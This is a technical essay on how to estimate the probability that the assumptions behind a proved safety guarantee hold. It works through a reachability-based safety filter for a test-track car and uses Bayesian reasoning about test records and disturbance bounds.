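# Estimating whether all the assumptions behind a conditional safety guarantee hold

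## What a conditional safety guarantee promises

A conditional safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system is safe if every assumption on a list is true. Control engineers prove such statements about drones, cars and robots, including those with machine-learned controllers too complicated to check directly. A common approach leaves the learned controller unchanged and adds a safety filter after it, which passes the controller's commands through but overrides any that would make a failure unavoidable. The proof is then about the filter, so it can apply to almost any controller.

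Whoever decides whether to run the machine needs the probability that the proof's assumptions hold for that machine on that day, or at least a defensible bound on it. The proof does not supply this probability. Developers of frontier AI face a similar difficulty when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) asked how much confidence the top-level claim of such an argument deserves, and found this hard to quantify. A car on a test track is an easier first example because its assumptions are few and concrete.

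### A car in a corridor

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for a full-scale electric passenger car driving near the limit of its tyres' grip. The car drives on a skidpad, a paved test area, and must stay inside a marked corridor. A professional driver or an autonomous racing controller proposes commands, and the filter determines what reaches the wheels.

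The car's state $x$ consists of eight numbers: distance along the track, sideways offset $e$ from the centreline, heading relative to the track, speed, yaw rate (how fast the car rotates), sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it travels), steering angle, and the commanded drive or brake force. The control $u$ sets how fast the steering angle and the force change. The model therefore accounts for the fact that a steering motor cannot jump from full left to full right.

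The disturbance $d$ stands for whatever the equations leave out. It has two channels here. One adds an unexplained yaw acceleration of up to 1 radian per second squared. The other adds a sideways velocity, which represents error in the measured lateral velocity or position and grows with speed. The dynamics are then

$$x' = f(x, u, d),$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which the state changes. The disturbance bound $\mathcal{D}$ is the set within which $d$ must stay. The function $f$ also depends on the friction between tyre and road. Sahin and colleagues make friction, corridor shape and the size of the disturbance into settings, so that one filter can serve many conditions. Fixing all three gives a single safety problem with a single guarantee.

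Failure needs a definition too. If the corridor extends $w$ metres to each side of the centreline, the margin is

$$l(x) = w - |e|,$$

and the failure set contains every state with $l(x) \le 0$. On the skidpad $w$ is 3.40 metres, so a car whose centre of gravity sits 2.4 metres left of the centreline has a margin of one metre.

### The value function

A positive margin does not make a car safe. A car one metre inside the line, pointing outwards at speed, may have no command left that saves it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method that computes the states from which some control can still keep the system out of failure under the worst allowed disturbance. It treats the problem as a game between two players. The control tries to keep the margin large, and the disturbance, free to do anything inside $\mathcal{D}$, tries to make it small. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*,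 write the result of the game as

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \; \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \; l(\xi(\tau)),$$

where $\xi$ is the path the car follows from state $x$ and $T$ is the end of the period considered. The formula reads from the inside out. The minimum picks the car's closest approach to the line, so a single crossing counts as failure even if the car comes back. The control then makes that closest approach as comfortable as it can, and the disturbance makes it as bad as it can. The disturbance may react to what the control has done so far, though it cannot foresee later commands. This small advantage pushes the answer towards caution.

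The function $V$ is the value function. The computation runs backwards in time. At the last step $V$ equals the margin $l$, and at each earlier step $k$

$$V(x,k) = \min\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{d} V(x_{\text{next}},\, k+1) \,\},$$

where $x_{\text{next}}$ is the state that $u$ and $d$ lead to. In words, a state is worth either its present margin or the best next value that the control can secure against the disturbance, whichever is smaller. Sahin and colleagues cover 12 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds, which makes 240 rounds of this.

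Stripping the car down to its sideways motion shows what comes out. Let $g$ be the gap to the line, $q$ the sideways speed towards it, $a$ the strongest sideways acceleration the tyres can supply away from the line, and $b$ the strongest push the disturbance can supply towards it, with $b$ smaller than $a$. The drift stops after $q^2 / 2(a-b)$ metres, so over a long enough period

$$V = g - \frac{q^2}{2(a-b)}.$$

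Suppose the gap is 0.8 metres, the drift is 2 metres per second and $a = 4$ metres per second squared. The value is about $+0.13$ metres if $b = 1$, so the state is safe, but $-0.2$ metres if $b = 2$, so the state is lost. The car's position and motion are the same in both cases, and only the disturbance bound $b$, which an engineer chose, has changed.

### How the filter uses the sign

The basic filter lets the driver's command through while $V$ is positive. When $V$ falls to zero, the filter substitutes the command that does most to raise $V$ against the worst disturbance. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) breaks any such filter into a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that swaps one for the other. Its running example is also a vehicle on a race track. The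 region the filter allows shrinks inwards from the track edges as the vehicle goes faster, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn away.

Switching only at the last moment interferes least, but it can make the controls chatter when a driver keeps pressing towards the line. Sahin and colleagues' filter therefore intervenes earlier, by limiting the proportion by which $V$ may fall over each short prediction step. It tests 129 candidate commands, including the driver's own, and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's. If none is acceptable, a recovery policy learned alongside the value function takes over.

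### The form of the guarantee

For a correctly computed value function, reachability theory supplies a theorem: a car that starts with $V > 0$ and obeys the filter never enters the failure set during the period considered. Put as a statement about a real car, the guarantee has the form

> If $A_1$ and $A_2$ and … and $A_n$, then no failure.

The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it provides no evidence that the assumptions hold. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of a physical system in its surroundings. The abstract guarantee and the assumptions together imply the operational one. Without the assumptions, the theorem applies only to the model.

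A false assumption does not imply a crash either. A brief disturbance above the assumed bound hardly matters when the car is in the middle of the corridor, but it matters a great deal near the line. Suppose that in the sideways example the engineer assumed $b = 1$ and the true push is 2. The filter lets a drift of 2 metres per second continue until the gap is 0.67 metres, where $V$ reaches zero. Stopping then takes 1 metre, so the car crosses the line still sliding at about 1.2 metres per second, even though the filter worked as designed and the theorem is still true.

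What the proof does deliver, in terms of probability, is an inequality. Every situation in which all the assumptions hold is a situation without failure, so

$$P(\text{no failure}) \ge P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n).$$

A conditional safety guarantee is useful because it replaces an open-ended question about everything a car might do with the question of whether a short list of assumptions holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. It writes the condition for safety as a logical formula over named assumptions, then estimates the probability that each one holds.

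Even the step from the assumptions to the safety conclusion has needed correction. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that the standard 2005 theorem linking the sign of $V$ to safety lacks a condition, roughly that the effects available to the disturbance form a set without gaps. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right. The old theorem then classifies some states with $V = 0$ as lost even though the control can escape from them, so the error there is on the cautious side. They do not think practitioners need to worry, and the car model meets the condition anyway because its disturbance enters linearly and ranges over a rectangle. Under their corrected rule, a state is safe if and only if $V > 0$.

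### Five assumptions

For the car, the list comes to five.

- $A_1$, model class: the equations $f$, with the assumed friction and some choice of disturbance, can reproduce the way the real car moves.
- $A_2$, disturbance bound: the disturbance needed to make the equations match reality stays inside $\mathcal{D}$.
- $A_3$, state estimate: the system's best guess of its own state, from satellite positioning and inertial sensors, is close enough to the truth for the filter to act on it.
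- $A_4$, numerics: the value function stored in the computer has the right sign, and the code uses it correctly.
- $A_5$, specification: the formal statement of what counts as failure covers the failures people care about.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a tradeoff that every designer faces when choosing the disturbance bound. A large bound shrinks the safe region and restricts the learning controller, while a small one may not cover the system's actual behaviour, in which case the guarantee may not apply. In the sideways example, raising the bound from $b = 1$ to $b = 2$ makes the filter intervene at 1.0 metre from the line instead of 0.67.

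Standard reachability assumes the state is known exactly, but a real filter evaluates $V$ at an estimate. Paudel and Borquez argue that this is unsound because the true state may already be unrecoverable when the filter engages, and because the estimation error keeps changing, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it two seconds later. Researchers also tend not to state this assumption. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels they attached, and sensing and perception for 8.5%.

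The numerics assumption depends heavily on how engineers compute $V$. The classical method stores it on a grid, and the stored values approach the true ones as the grid becomes finer. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues needed about 159 million grid points for a car with five state variables, and they put the practical limit at around six. The eight-state car exceeds that limit, so Sahin and colleagues train a neural network to approximate $V$. No convergence theorem covers their network, and they call the result an "uncertified certificate". The guarantee for their car therefore relies on $A_4$ where it could otherwise rely on a proof.

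In the specification, the margin $l$ is measured from the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel can cross the line while $l$ is still well above zero. The car could also roll over inside the corridor without violating any constraint the filter enforces.

### Confidence, doubt and failure rates

Most of these assumptions need a subjective probability because they have no frequency to measure. The stored value function, for example, is either right or wrong, and rerunning the same code can't show how often it is right. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim $X$ as an assessor's estimate of the probability that $X$ is true, written $P(X)$. Doubt is $1 - P(X)$, so an assessor who is 95% confident in the disturbance bound has a doubt of 5%.

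Some authors object that such numbers convey false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby take the objection seriously and cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had grave qualitative worries. But they also cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people read "fair chance" in different ways. Using numbers at least exposes disagreement that vague words hide.

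The guarantee needs all its assumptions at once, so the quantity of interest is the probability of a conjunction, a claim of the form "$A$ and $B$". For two claims,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of $B$ given that $A$ is true. If learning that $A$ is true would not change an assessor's confidence in $B$, the two are independent. Then $P(B \mid A)$ equals $P(B)$, and the probability that both hold is $P(A)P(B)$.

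Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.95 to the assumption about the disturbance bound and 0.96 to the assumption about the state estimate for a given session. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is $0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.912$. But a rough surface might disturb both the car and its sensors. A session in which the bound holds would then probably be a smooth one, and the assessor might give the state-estimate assumption 0.99 given that the bound holds. The probability that both hold rises to about 0.94, and the probability that at least one fails drops from nearly 9% to about 6%, although the two individual probabilities are unchanged.

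One confusion does real damage in this area. A claim can contain a probability of its own. "The position error exceeds 30 centimetres in at most 1 session in 10,000" is such a claim, and the rate inside it describes the world. An assessor's confidence that the claim is true is a separate number. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind of probability internal and the second external. Say the confidence is 0.9, and that if the claim is false the true rate is 1 in 100. The chance of an excessive error in the next session is then about

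$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00109,$$

or roughly eleven times the rate in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten possibility that the claim is wrong.

The "confidence level" of a statistical test can be misread in the same way. Wang and colleagues check learned value functions by simulating a million randomly chosen starting states. They report with confidence $1 - 10^{-10}$ that at most 1% of the region marked safe is unsafe. This confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample of starting states. It assumes the simulator is accurate, so an assessor with ordinary doubts about the simulator will have far less confidence in the car.

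## Writing the assumptions as statements that can be true or false

An assessor cannot attach a probability to "the model is good", because two engineers may both agree with it but mean different things, and no measurement would show which of them was wrong. Li and colleagues therefore define an assumption as a statement that is either true or false of a given system in a given environment, and they require that either outcome be possible. They excluded premises such as "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because nothing would count as a violation.

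### From a premise to an event

The rewriting takes four decisions. For "the model is good" they might be these.

1. Choose something measurable. Here it is the residual, the difference between how fast the car's state really changes and the rate that the equations give when the disturbance is zero.
2. Fix the scope: this car on these tyres, on dry pavement at this skidpad, at speeds that the training covered.
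3. Fix the period, for example all 100 sessions of a planned deployment.
4. Set a pass condition: the residual stays inside stated limits at every moment.

The premise becomes "throughout 100 dry sessions on this skidpad, the residual stays inside these limits", which one bad reading can refute.

The scope has to name an environment, because a model can be right in one and wrong in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) define validity relative to an environment for systems that estimate their state from camera images. They build a set of possible systems from data gathered in one environment, and a verifier computes $\beta$, an upper bound on the chance of failure for any member of the set. The model is valid in a new environment if the system, placed there, still belongs to the set. They estimate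 the probability that it does, $1-\gamma$, from fresh data. The final claim is that, with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. Moving to another environment changes $\gamma$ but doesn't require repeating the verification.

Leaving out the period a probability covers can change what a claim means. Paudel and Borquez prove that a robot using their filter is clear of failure with probability at least 0.989 at each instant, if its estimation errors follow the assumed bell curve. They do not prove this bound for a whole run. If a run contained 100 moments with independent errors, the same reasoning would guarantee only $0.989^{100}$, or about 0.33, for the run. Successive errors are seldom independent, so the true figure would differ, but without a stated period a reader can't tell whether 0.989 applies to each instant or to the whole run.

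The pass condition has to match the proof. A theorem that requires the disturbance to stay inside $\mathcal{D}$ guarantees nothing if the disturbance stays inside only 99% of the time. Some proofs tolerate lapses. Li and colleagues describe one that allows up to $k$ missing measurements in any window of $m$, so the right pass condition for it is "at most $k$ measurements are missing in any window of $m$".

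### The five statements for the car

The two disturbance channels in Sahin and colleagues' equations, yaw acceleration and sideways velocity, cannot reproduce an error anywhere else, such as in how quickly the car slows under braking. The model-class assumption $A_1$ is therefore that the residual is zero outside those two channels. No real car meets this exactly, so the statement needs a small tolerance. To allow for it, the engineer must either add a little disturbance to every equation or make the filter intervene while $V$ is still some way above zero.

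The disturbance-bound assumption $A_2$ covers the two remaining channels. For the sessions with the autonomous racing controller, Sahin and colleagues set the disturbance to 0.6 of its full size. $A_2$ is then the statement that the unexplained yaw acceleration never exceeds 0.6 radians per second squared and the unexplained sideways velocity never exceeds $0.18(v+1)$ metres per second at speed $v$. At 15 metres per second, the sideways bound is about 2.9 metres per second, which is generous.

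The filter's margin determines how much error in the state estimate is acceptable. In the sideways example with $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and a drift of 2 metres per second, an error of 0.1 metres in the gap changes $V$ by 0.1 metres, and an error of 0.1 metres per second in the drift changes it by about 0.07 metres. A filter that intervenes at $V = 0.2$ instead of zero can tolerate both errors. $A_3$ can then be the statement that at every update the estimated gap is within 0.1 metres of the truth and the estimated drift is within 0.1 metres per second. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends writing such limits as contracts between components, so that the error bound guaranteed for the estimator matches the one assumed in the filter's proof.

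Leaving $A_3$ unstated can be dangerous. Paudel and Borquez ran an ordinary reachability filter on noisy estimates in simulation. A quadrotor in worst-case wind collided in 70.8% of runs. A simple car model collided in 61.3% of runs with no external disturbance, so estimation error alone caused those collisions.

The numerics assumption $A_4$ only has to exclude errors in one direction. If the stored value is too low, the filter intervenes needlessly, but if it is positive where the true value is not, the filter permits a state from which the car may be unable to recover. $A_4$ is therefore the assumption that the stored value is never positive where the true value is zero or less, and that the commands the program sends are good enough to keep the true value positive.

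The specification assumption $A_5$ says that none of the harms on a list the operator wrote beforehand can happen while the car's centre of gravity stays inside the corridor. Suppose the car is 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide. Its corners are about 2.6 metres from its middle, so a car sliding broadside along the corridor's edge could hit something 2.5 metres outside it. The list can therefore include hitting a barrier only if the site keeps a strip wider than 2.6 metres clear beyond the edge.

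### Actuators, timing, the start and the code

Four further conditions are easy to forget. Each can go under one of the five assumptions, provided that someone writes it there.

The first concerns the actuators. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies a reachability filter to motorsport, defines the filter's operating domain by the failure set and the available controls. In Sahin and colleagues' model, the steering can turn at up to 0.6 radians per second, so turning from one extreme to the other takes about 1.8 seconds. If the real motor managed only 0.4, the same movement would take 2.7 seconds, and the value function would be based on manoeuvres that the car cannot perform. $A_1$ should therefore include the statement that the motors deliver any command within the modelled limits. Its scope should also exclude overheated motors, because Sahin and colleagues leave thermal degradation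 outside their specification.

A subtler problem is timing. Many reachability proofs let the control change at any instant, but a computer updates it in steps, and a vehicle can leave the safe region between updates. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a small robot car driving among obstacles at 0.3 metres per second. The robot had perfect state estimates and an exact model, so timing was the main remaining source of failure. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the ordinary filter kept only 5 to 11 runs in 100 free of collisions. When Borquez made the filter act earlier, in every state from which the robot could reach an unrecoverable state within one update interval, 67 to 86 runs in 100 were safe.

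Borquez offers a proof that the earlier trigger guarantees safety, but some runs failed. The proof relies on a theorem that the filter's safe command keeps the robot safe once the filter has taken over, and that theorem assumes commands can change at any instant. The earlier trigger dealt with late activation but left this timing assumption in a later step of the proof. Borquez accepts that the method gives no guarantee.

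The car's value function uses 0.05-second steps, so it already allows for a command held that long, but not for a longer delay. At a drift of 2 metres per second, each extra 0.05 seconds of delay uses up 0.1 metres of the gap. $A_4$ should therefore include the condition that every command reaches the actuators within 0.05 seconds of the measurement it is based on.

The guarantee also applies only to a car that starts inside the safe set. Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees hold only for a declared set of starting states, although such conditions made up only 6.0% of the labels they attached to assumptions. The program can refuse to engage unless the stored value at the estimated state exceeds the margin. A safe start then follows from $A_3$ and $A_4$, so we don't have to assign it a separate doubt. Switching the filter back on mid-session counts as a new start.

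Last, the code has to match the mathematics. The model measures sideways offset as positive to the left. A program that treated it as positive to the right would steer towards the line it was meant to avoid, even if its value function were correct. This requirement also belongs under $A_4$.

### Where the model ends and the disturbance begins

In the sideways example, $V$ depends on the tyres' strength $a$ and the disturbance's push $b$ only through the difference $a - b$. Tyres that supply 3.5 metres per second squared instead of 4, with a push of 1, give the same $V$ as full-strength tyres with a push of 1.5. At a gap of 0.8 metres and a drift of 2 metres per second, $V$ falls from 0.13 metres to zero in both cases. An engineer can therefore treat weak tyres as a model error or as part of the disturbance. *Staying on Spec* (2026) permits the second option, since its disturbance set may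 include uncertain model parameters as well as outside forces.

Either choice works if everyone makes the same one. Suppose one team assigns a 2% doubt to the tyre figure. Another team estimates the disturbance from driving logs using $a = 4$, so weak tyres appear in its results as extra disturbance, and it raises its doubt about the disturbance bound. The assessment then counts one defect twice. It is worse if neither team counts the defect. This can happen if the first team ignores the tyre figure because it expects the disturbance bound to absorb any error, while the second measures wind and bumps with the car coasting in a straight line, when the tyres produce little sideways force.

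Measurements also mix the two. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) estimates disturbances by applying no control near the system's resting point and treating the next measured state as the disturbance. That estimate includes some of the system's own motion, and the bound on the resulting error grows with distance from the resting point.

The definitions above avoid double counting between $A_1$ and $A_2$ because they divide a single residual by channel. A drifting position estimate could still fall under either $A_2$ or $A_3$, because the sideways-velocity channel also covers localisation error. Here it falls under $A_3$, so the residual for $A_2$ must come from reference measurements more accurate than the car's own estimate.

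### Sufficient assumptions and the formula that joins them

Ruchkin and colleagues treat an assumption as a set of permitted combinations of starting state, equations of motion and sensor behaviour. They call it sufficient if verification succeeds for the whole set, which implies nothing about combinations outside it. Li and colleagues use the seemingly opposite term "necessary condition" to mean that the proof requires the assumption, though the system could be safe without it.

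Ruchkin and colleagues measured how often a system stays safe when its assumptions fail. A simulated car climbing a hill stayed safe 18% of the time, and a simulated underwater vehicle 6%. These shares are low partly because the method calls for assumptions whose failure tends to cause an accident. The track car's measured accelerations differed from the model's by up to 3.22 metres per second squared in one direction, so a strict version of $A_1$ was probably false. The car still stayed in the corridor in every session.

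The exact condition that a verifier establishes is often awkward to assess, and engineers replace it with simpler ones. In the sideways example, a value function computed with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ is safe to use whenever the true $a - b$ is at least 3. It is easier to ask separately whether $a$ is at least 4 and whether $b$ is at most 1. Together these imply the exact condition, though they also reject some harmless cases, such as $a = 4.5$ with $b = 1.3$. Ruchkin and colleagues require the implication to run in this direction. If $\psi(A_1, \dots, A_n)$ is the logical formula over the simpler assumptions and $A$ is the exact condition, then $\psi$ must imply $A$, which gives

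$$P(\psi(A_1, \dots, A_n)) \le P(A).$$

A looser substitute, such as "$a$ is at least 3.5 and $b$ is at most 1", would allow cases with $a - b = 2.5$. Someone could then be more confident in the substitute than they should be in the guarantee.

The formula can also contain "or". If a car has two positioning systems and either one is enough, the condition is "$E_1$ or $E_2$", where $E_i$ is the statement that system $i$ is accurate. If the doubt in each is 0.05 and the systems fail independently, the doubt in the condition is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. But when the systems disagree, the car must also choose which one to use. The full condition is then "($E_1$ or $E_2$) and $S$", where $S$ is the statement that the car chooses correctly, and the doubt in $S$ may well be larger than the doubt in either $E_1$ or $E_2$.

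A formula can also change with the situation. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, lists six assumptions for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Three must always hold: the vehicle is in a state for which verification passed, it moves as modelled, and its readings of the pipeline are accurate within a bound. When it has detected an obstacle, the measured distance to the obstacle must also be accurate and the detection must not be a false alarm. When it has detected nothing, it must not have missed an obstacle. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the false-alarm and missed-obstacle conditions, contrary to the explanation beside it.) Requiring all six at all times would also be valid, but it would lower the confidence unnecessarily. The assumptions for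 the car on the skidpad don't change with the situation, so its formula is $A_1$ and $A_2$ and $A_3$ and $A_4$ and $A_5$.

### Standing and per-session assumptions

A standing assumption is true or false once for the whole deployment. The stored value function is an example, since it is the same file in every session. A per-session assumption, such as a limit on gusts of wind, can hold on Monday and fail on Tuesday. If the doubt for one session is $r$ and the sessions are independent, the assumption survives all $N$ sessions with probability $(1-r)^N$. The doubt over the deployment is therefore

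$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 0.001$ this comes to 0.095 over 100 sessions and 0.63 over 1,000. A standing doubt of 0.02 stays at 0.02 in both cases.

Listing standing and per-session doubts side by side can lead to mistakes. Over 100 sessions, a per-session doubt of 0.001 grows to nearly five times a standing doubt of 0.02, even though it looks negligible beside it. Applying the formula to the standing doubt is just as wrong, because it would turn 0.02 into 0.87.

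Uncertainty about the rate $r$ is also a standing doubt, because whichever rate is true applies to every session. For the earlier claim about position errors (90% confidence in a rate of 0.0001, otherwise 0.01), putting the average rate of 0.00109 into the formula gives 0.10 for 100 sessions, but the correct answer is 0.07. Some assumptions can fail either for all sessions or for individual ones, and these are best split. A wrongly measured antenna position affects the state estimate in every session, while poor satellite reception may affect only one.

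This worked example uses a deployment of 100 sessions on the dry skidpad. The doubts below are invented; real ones would need evidence. Each doubt is the probability that the statement is false at some point in the 100 sessions. For simplicity, the example treats the state estimate as purely per-session. If sessions are independent, the 0.03 for the disturbance bound corresponds to about 3 in 10,000 per session, and the 0.01 for the state estimate to about 1 in 10,000.

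| Assumption | Statement | Kind | Invented doubt over 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$, model class | Outside the two disturbance channels, the equations match the car's motion within tolerance, and the motors deliver the modelled rates | Standing | 0.02 |
| $A_2$, disturbance bound | Unexplained yaw acceleration and sideways velocity stay inside $\mathcal{D}$ | Per-session | 0.03 |
| $A_3$, state estimate | At every update the estimate is within the stated error limits | Per-session | 0.01 |
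| $A_4$, numerics | The stored value is never positive where the true value is not, and the code applies it correctly and on time | Standing | 0.005 |
| $A_5$, specification | No harm on the operator's list can happen while the centre of gravity stays inside the corridor | Standing | 0.05 |

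## Estimating the assumptions that can be measured: model, disturbance and state estimate

Instruments can show directly whether the car moves as the equations predict ($A_1$), whether the disturbance stays inside its bound ($A_2$) and whether the state estimate is accurate ($A_3$). The simplest evidence for any of these assumptions is a series of test sessions in which that assumption never failed.

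### What a clean record is worth

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the program handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that its probability of failure per demand is below 0.001.

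That number matches a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. A program with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a long clean record makes large values of $p$ implausible. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that $p$ still exceeds a limit $b$ is

$$P(p > b) = (1-b)^{n+1}.$$

With $b = 0.001$ and $n = 4{,}602$, this comes to 0.01. A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests, about 46,000.

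The 99% depends on two assumptions: whoever judges the tests catches every failure and raises no false alarms (a "perfect oracle"), and each kind of demand is as likely in testing as in use. Bishop and colleagues point out that a real assessor would not be certain of either assumption, and that this doubt lowers confidence further.

For the car, the assessor wants to know whether $A_2$ will hold for the next 100 sessions. Let $r$ be the chance that it fails in any one session, again with a uniform prior. After $n$ clean sessions,

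$$P(\text{next 100 clean}) = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-r)^{n+100}\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r)^{n}\,dr} = \frac{n+1}{n+101}.$$

So 300 clean sessions give $301/401$, or about 75%. Reaching 97%, to match the 3% doubt for $A_2$ in the table of invented doubts, would take about 3,230 clean sessions, which is most of a year at ten a day. Reaching the 1% doubt in the state estimate would take about 9,900.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. Bishop and colleagues also consider an expert who thinks the failure probability might be exactly zero. If an assessor gives 10% to the possibility that $A_2$ cannot fail and spreads the other 90% uniformly over $r$, then after 300 clean sessions the chance that the next 100 are clean is 99.3% instead of 75%. Bishop and colleagues find such a belief plausible for a very simple system with a partial proof of correctness, but not for one that everyone expects to fail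 eventually. A limit on unexplained yaw acceleration is closer to a system that is expected to fail, since a large enough bump would break it. To justify the 99.3%, an assessor needs a physical reason why no such bump can occur on this skidpad.

### Sessions that resemble one another

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions on the same day share a surface, a set of tyres and the weather. Suppose that $A_2$ depends only on the state of the surface, which changes from day to day. If the team drove its 300 sessions in five days, it has only five independent observations. If it spreads the 100 deployment sessions over 20 days, the chance that all are clean is $(5+1)/(5+21)$, or 23%.

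Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures cluster. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can lead an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes, and a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next one more likely. They describe this clustering using $x$, the probability that any given run fails, and $\lambda$, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. If $\lambda = x$, the runs are independent. If $\lambda = 1$, every run has the same outcome as the first. A clean record of any length then has probability $1 - x$, so clean tests after the first add no evidence.

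Salako and Zhao then compute the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs. In one of their examples, the assessor is 70% sure that a reactor protection system has no faults and wants its failure probability to be below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also assigns a 10% probability to failures clustering, their formula limits confidence to about $0.7/(0.7+0.1)$, or 87.5%, no matter how many tests the system passes without failure.

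If an assessor does not think perfection possible, confidence rises at first but eventually falls as clean tests accumulate, because a very long clean record starts to favour other explanations, such as tests that were too easy or failures that nobody noticed. A few isolated failures can even let confidence recover, because they show that failures do not come in one unbroken block. These are worst cases over all the priors an assessor might hold, so a real assessor may be more confident. Still, Salako and Zhao warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that ignoring even the slightest correlation between tests can, in the worst case, leave an assessor dangerously overconfident.

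Test conditions also tend to be narrower than conditions of use. Sahin and colleagues drove their car on two skidpad shapes, always on dry pavement with no rain in the previous 24 hours. Modelled surface temperatures were between 27.6 and 48.3 °C, so their record is direct evidence about warm, dry days. A dry morning at 5 °C fits the written scope of "dry pavement" but is outside the conditions they tested.

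Engineers can cause the same problem by adjusting the filter. If the filter takes over earlier, the car enters different states, so sessions recorded under the old setting no longer represent what happens in use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) first corrects the switching point of a learned reachability filter to allow for errors in the value function, then verifies safety again on the situations that the corrected filter produces.

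### Bounds learned from residuals

A clean record shows only that the residual stayed inside the limit in each session, so a session that nearly reached the limit counts the same as one that stayed far below it. Methods that learn a bound from the residuals themselves use more of the data, but each adds assumptions that an assessor also has to doubt.

Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state, $d(x)$. Residuals give noisy readings of $d$ at the states the vehicle visits. A Gaussian process then extends these readings to other states. This is a statistical model that gives a bell curve for $d(x)$ at every $x$, narrow near the data and wide far from it. The disturbance bound at $x$ is an interval around the middle of the curve for each channel:

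$$\bar d(x) \pm z\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and the designer chooses $z$ so that all channels lie inside their intervals with probability $p$. With two channels and $p = 0.95$, $z$ is about 2.24. If the data put the unexplained yaw acceleration at some state at 0.1 radians per second squared with a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval runs from $-0.35$ to $0.55$, just inside the car's limit of 0.6.

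That 95% applies to one state, but the safety theorem needs the bound to hold at every state on a boundary around the safe region, such as the set where $V = 0$. Fisac and colleagues could not compute this joint probability exactly because the boundary contains infinitely many states, so they approximate it on sample points. The numerical methods they cite handle only about 25 points at once. If the disturbances at those points were independent, the probability that the bound holds at all 25 would be $0.95^{25}$, or about 28%. Disturbances at neighbouring states are similar, so the true probability is higher. How much higher depends on the kernel, the part of the model that sets how similar the disturbances at two states should be.

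An assessor who uses this bound therefore makes several new assumptions. The kernel must describe the real disturbance, the disturbance must vary smoothly with the state, measurement noise must follow a normal distribution, and the vehicle's state must be known. The disturbance must also be the same whenever the vehicle returns to the same state, an assumption that gusts of wind violate. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input where conditions drift slowly.

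Some researchers assume that the disturbance is one fixed function whose norm, roughly a measure of how large and how wiggly it is, stays below a known number, rather than treating the kernel as a belief about which disturbances are likely. This yields a valid multiplier in place of $z$. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends bounds of this non-Bayesian kind when a controller needs robust safety guarantees. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) studied algorithms that use the same kind of regression to tune a controller on a real machine while trying to avoid unsafe settings. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of the most popular family of these algorithms replaced the valid multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost its guarantee. In their simulations,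 both the rule of thumb and a wrong limit on the norm led to safety violations. They know of no way to derive a valid limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) still describes this as a severe obstacle to using such bounds in practice.

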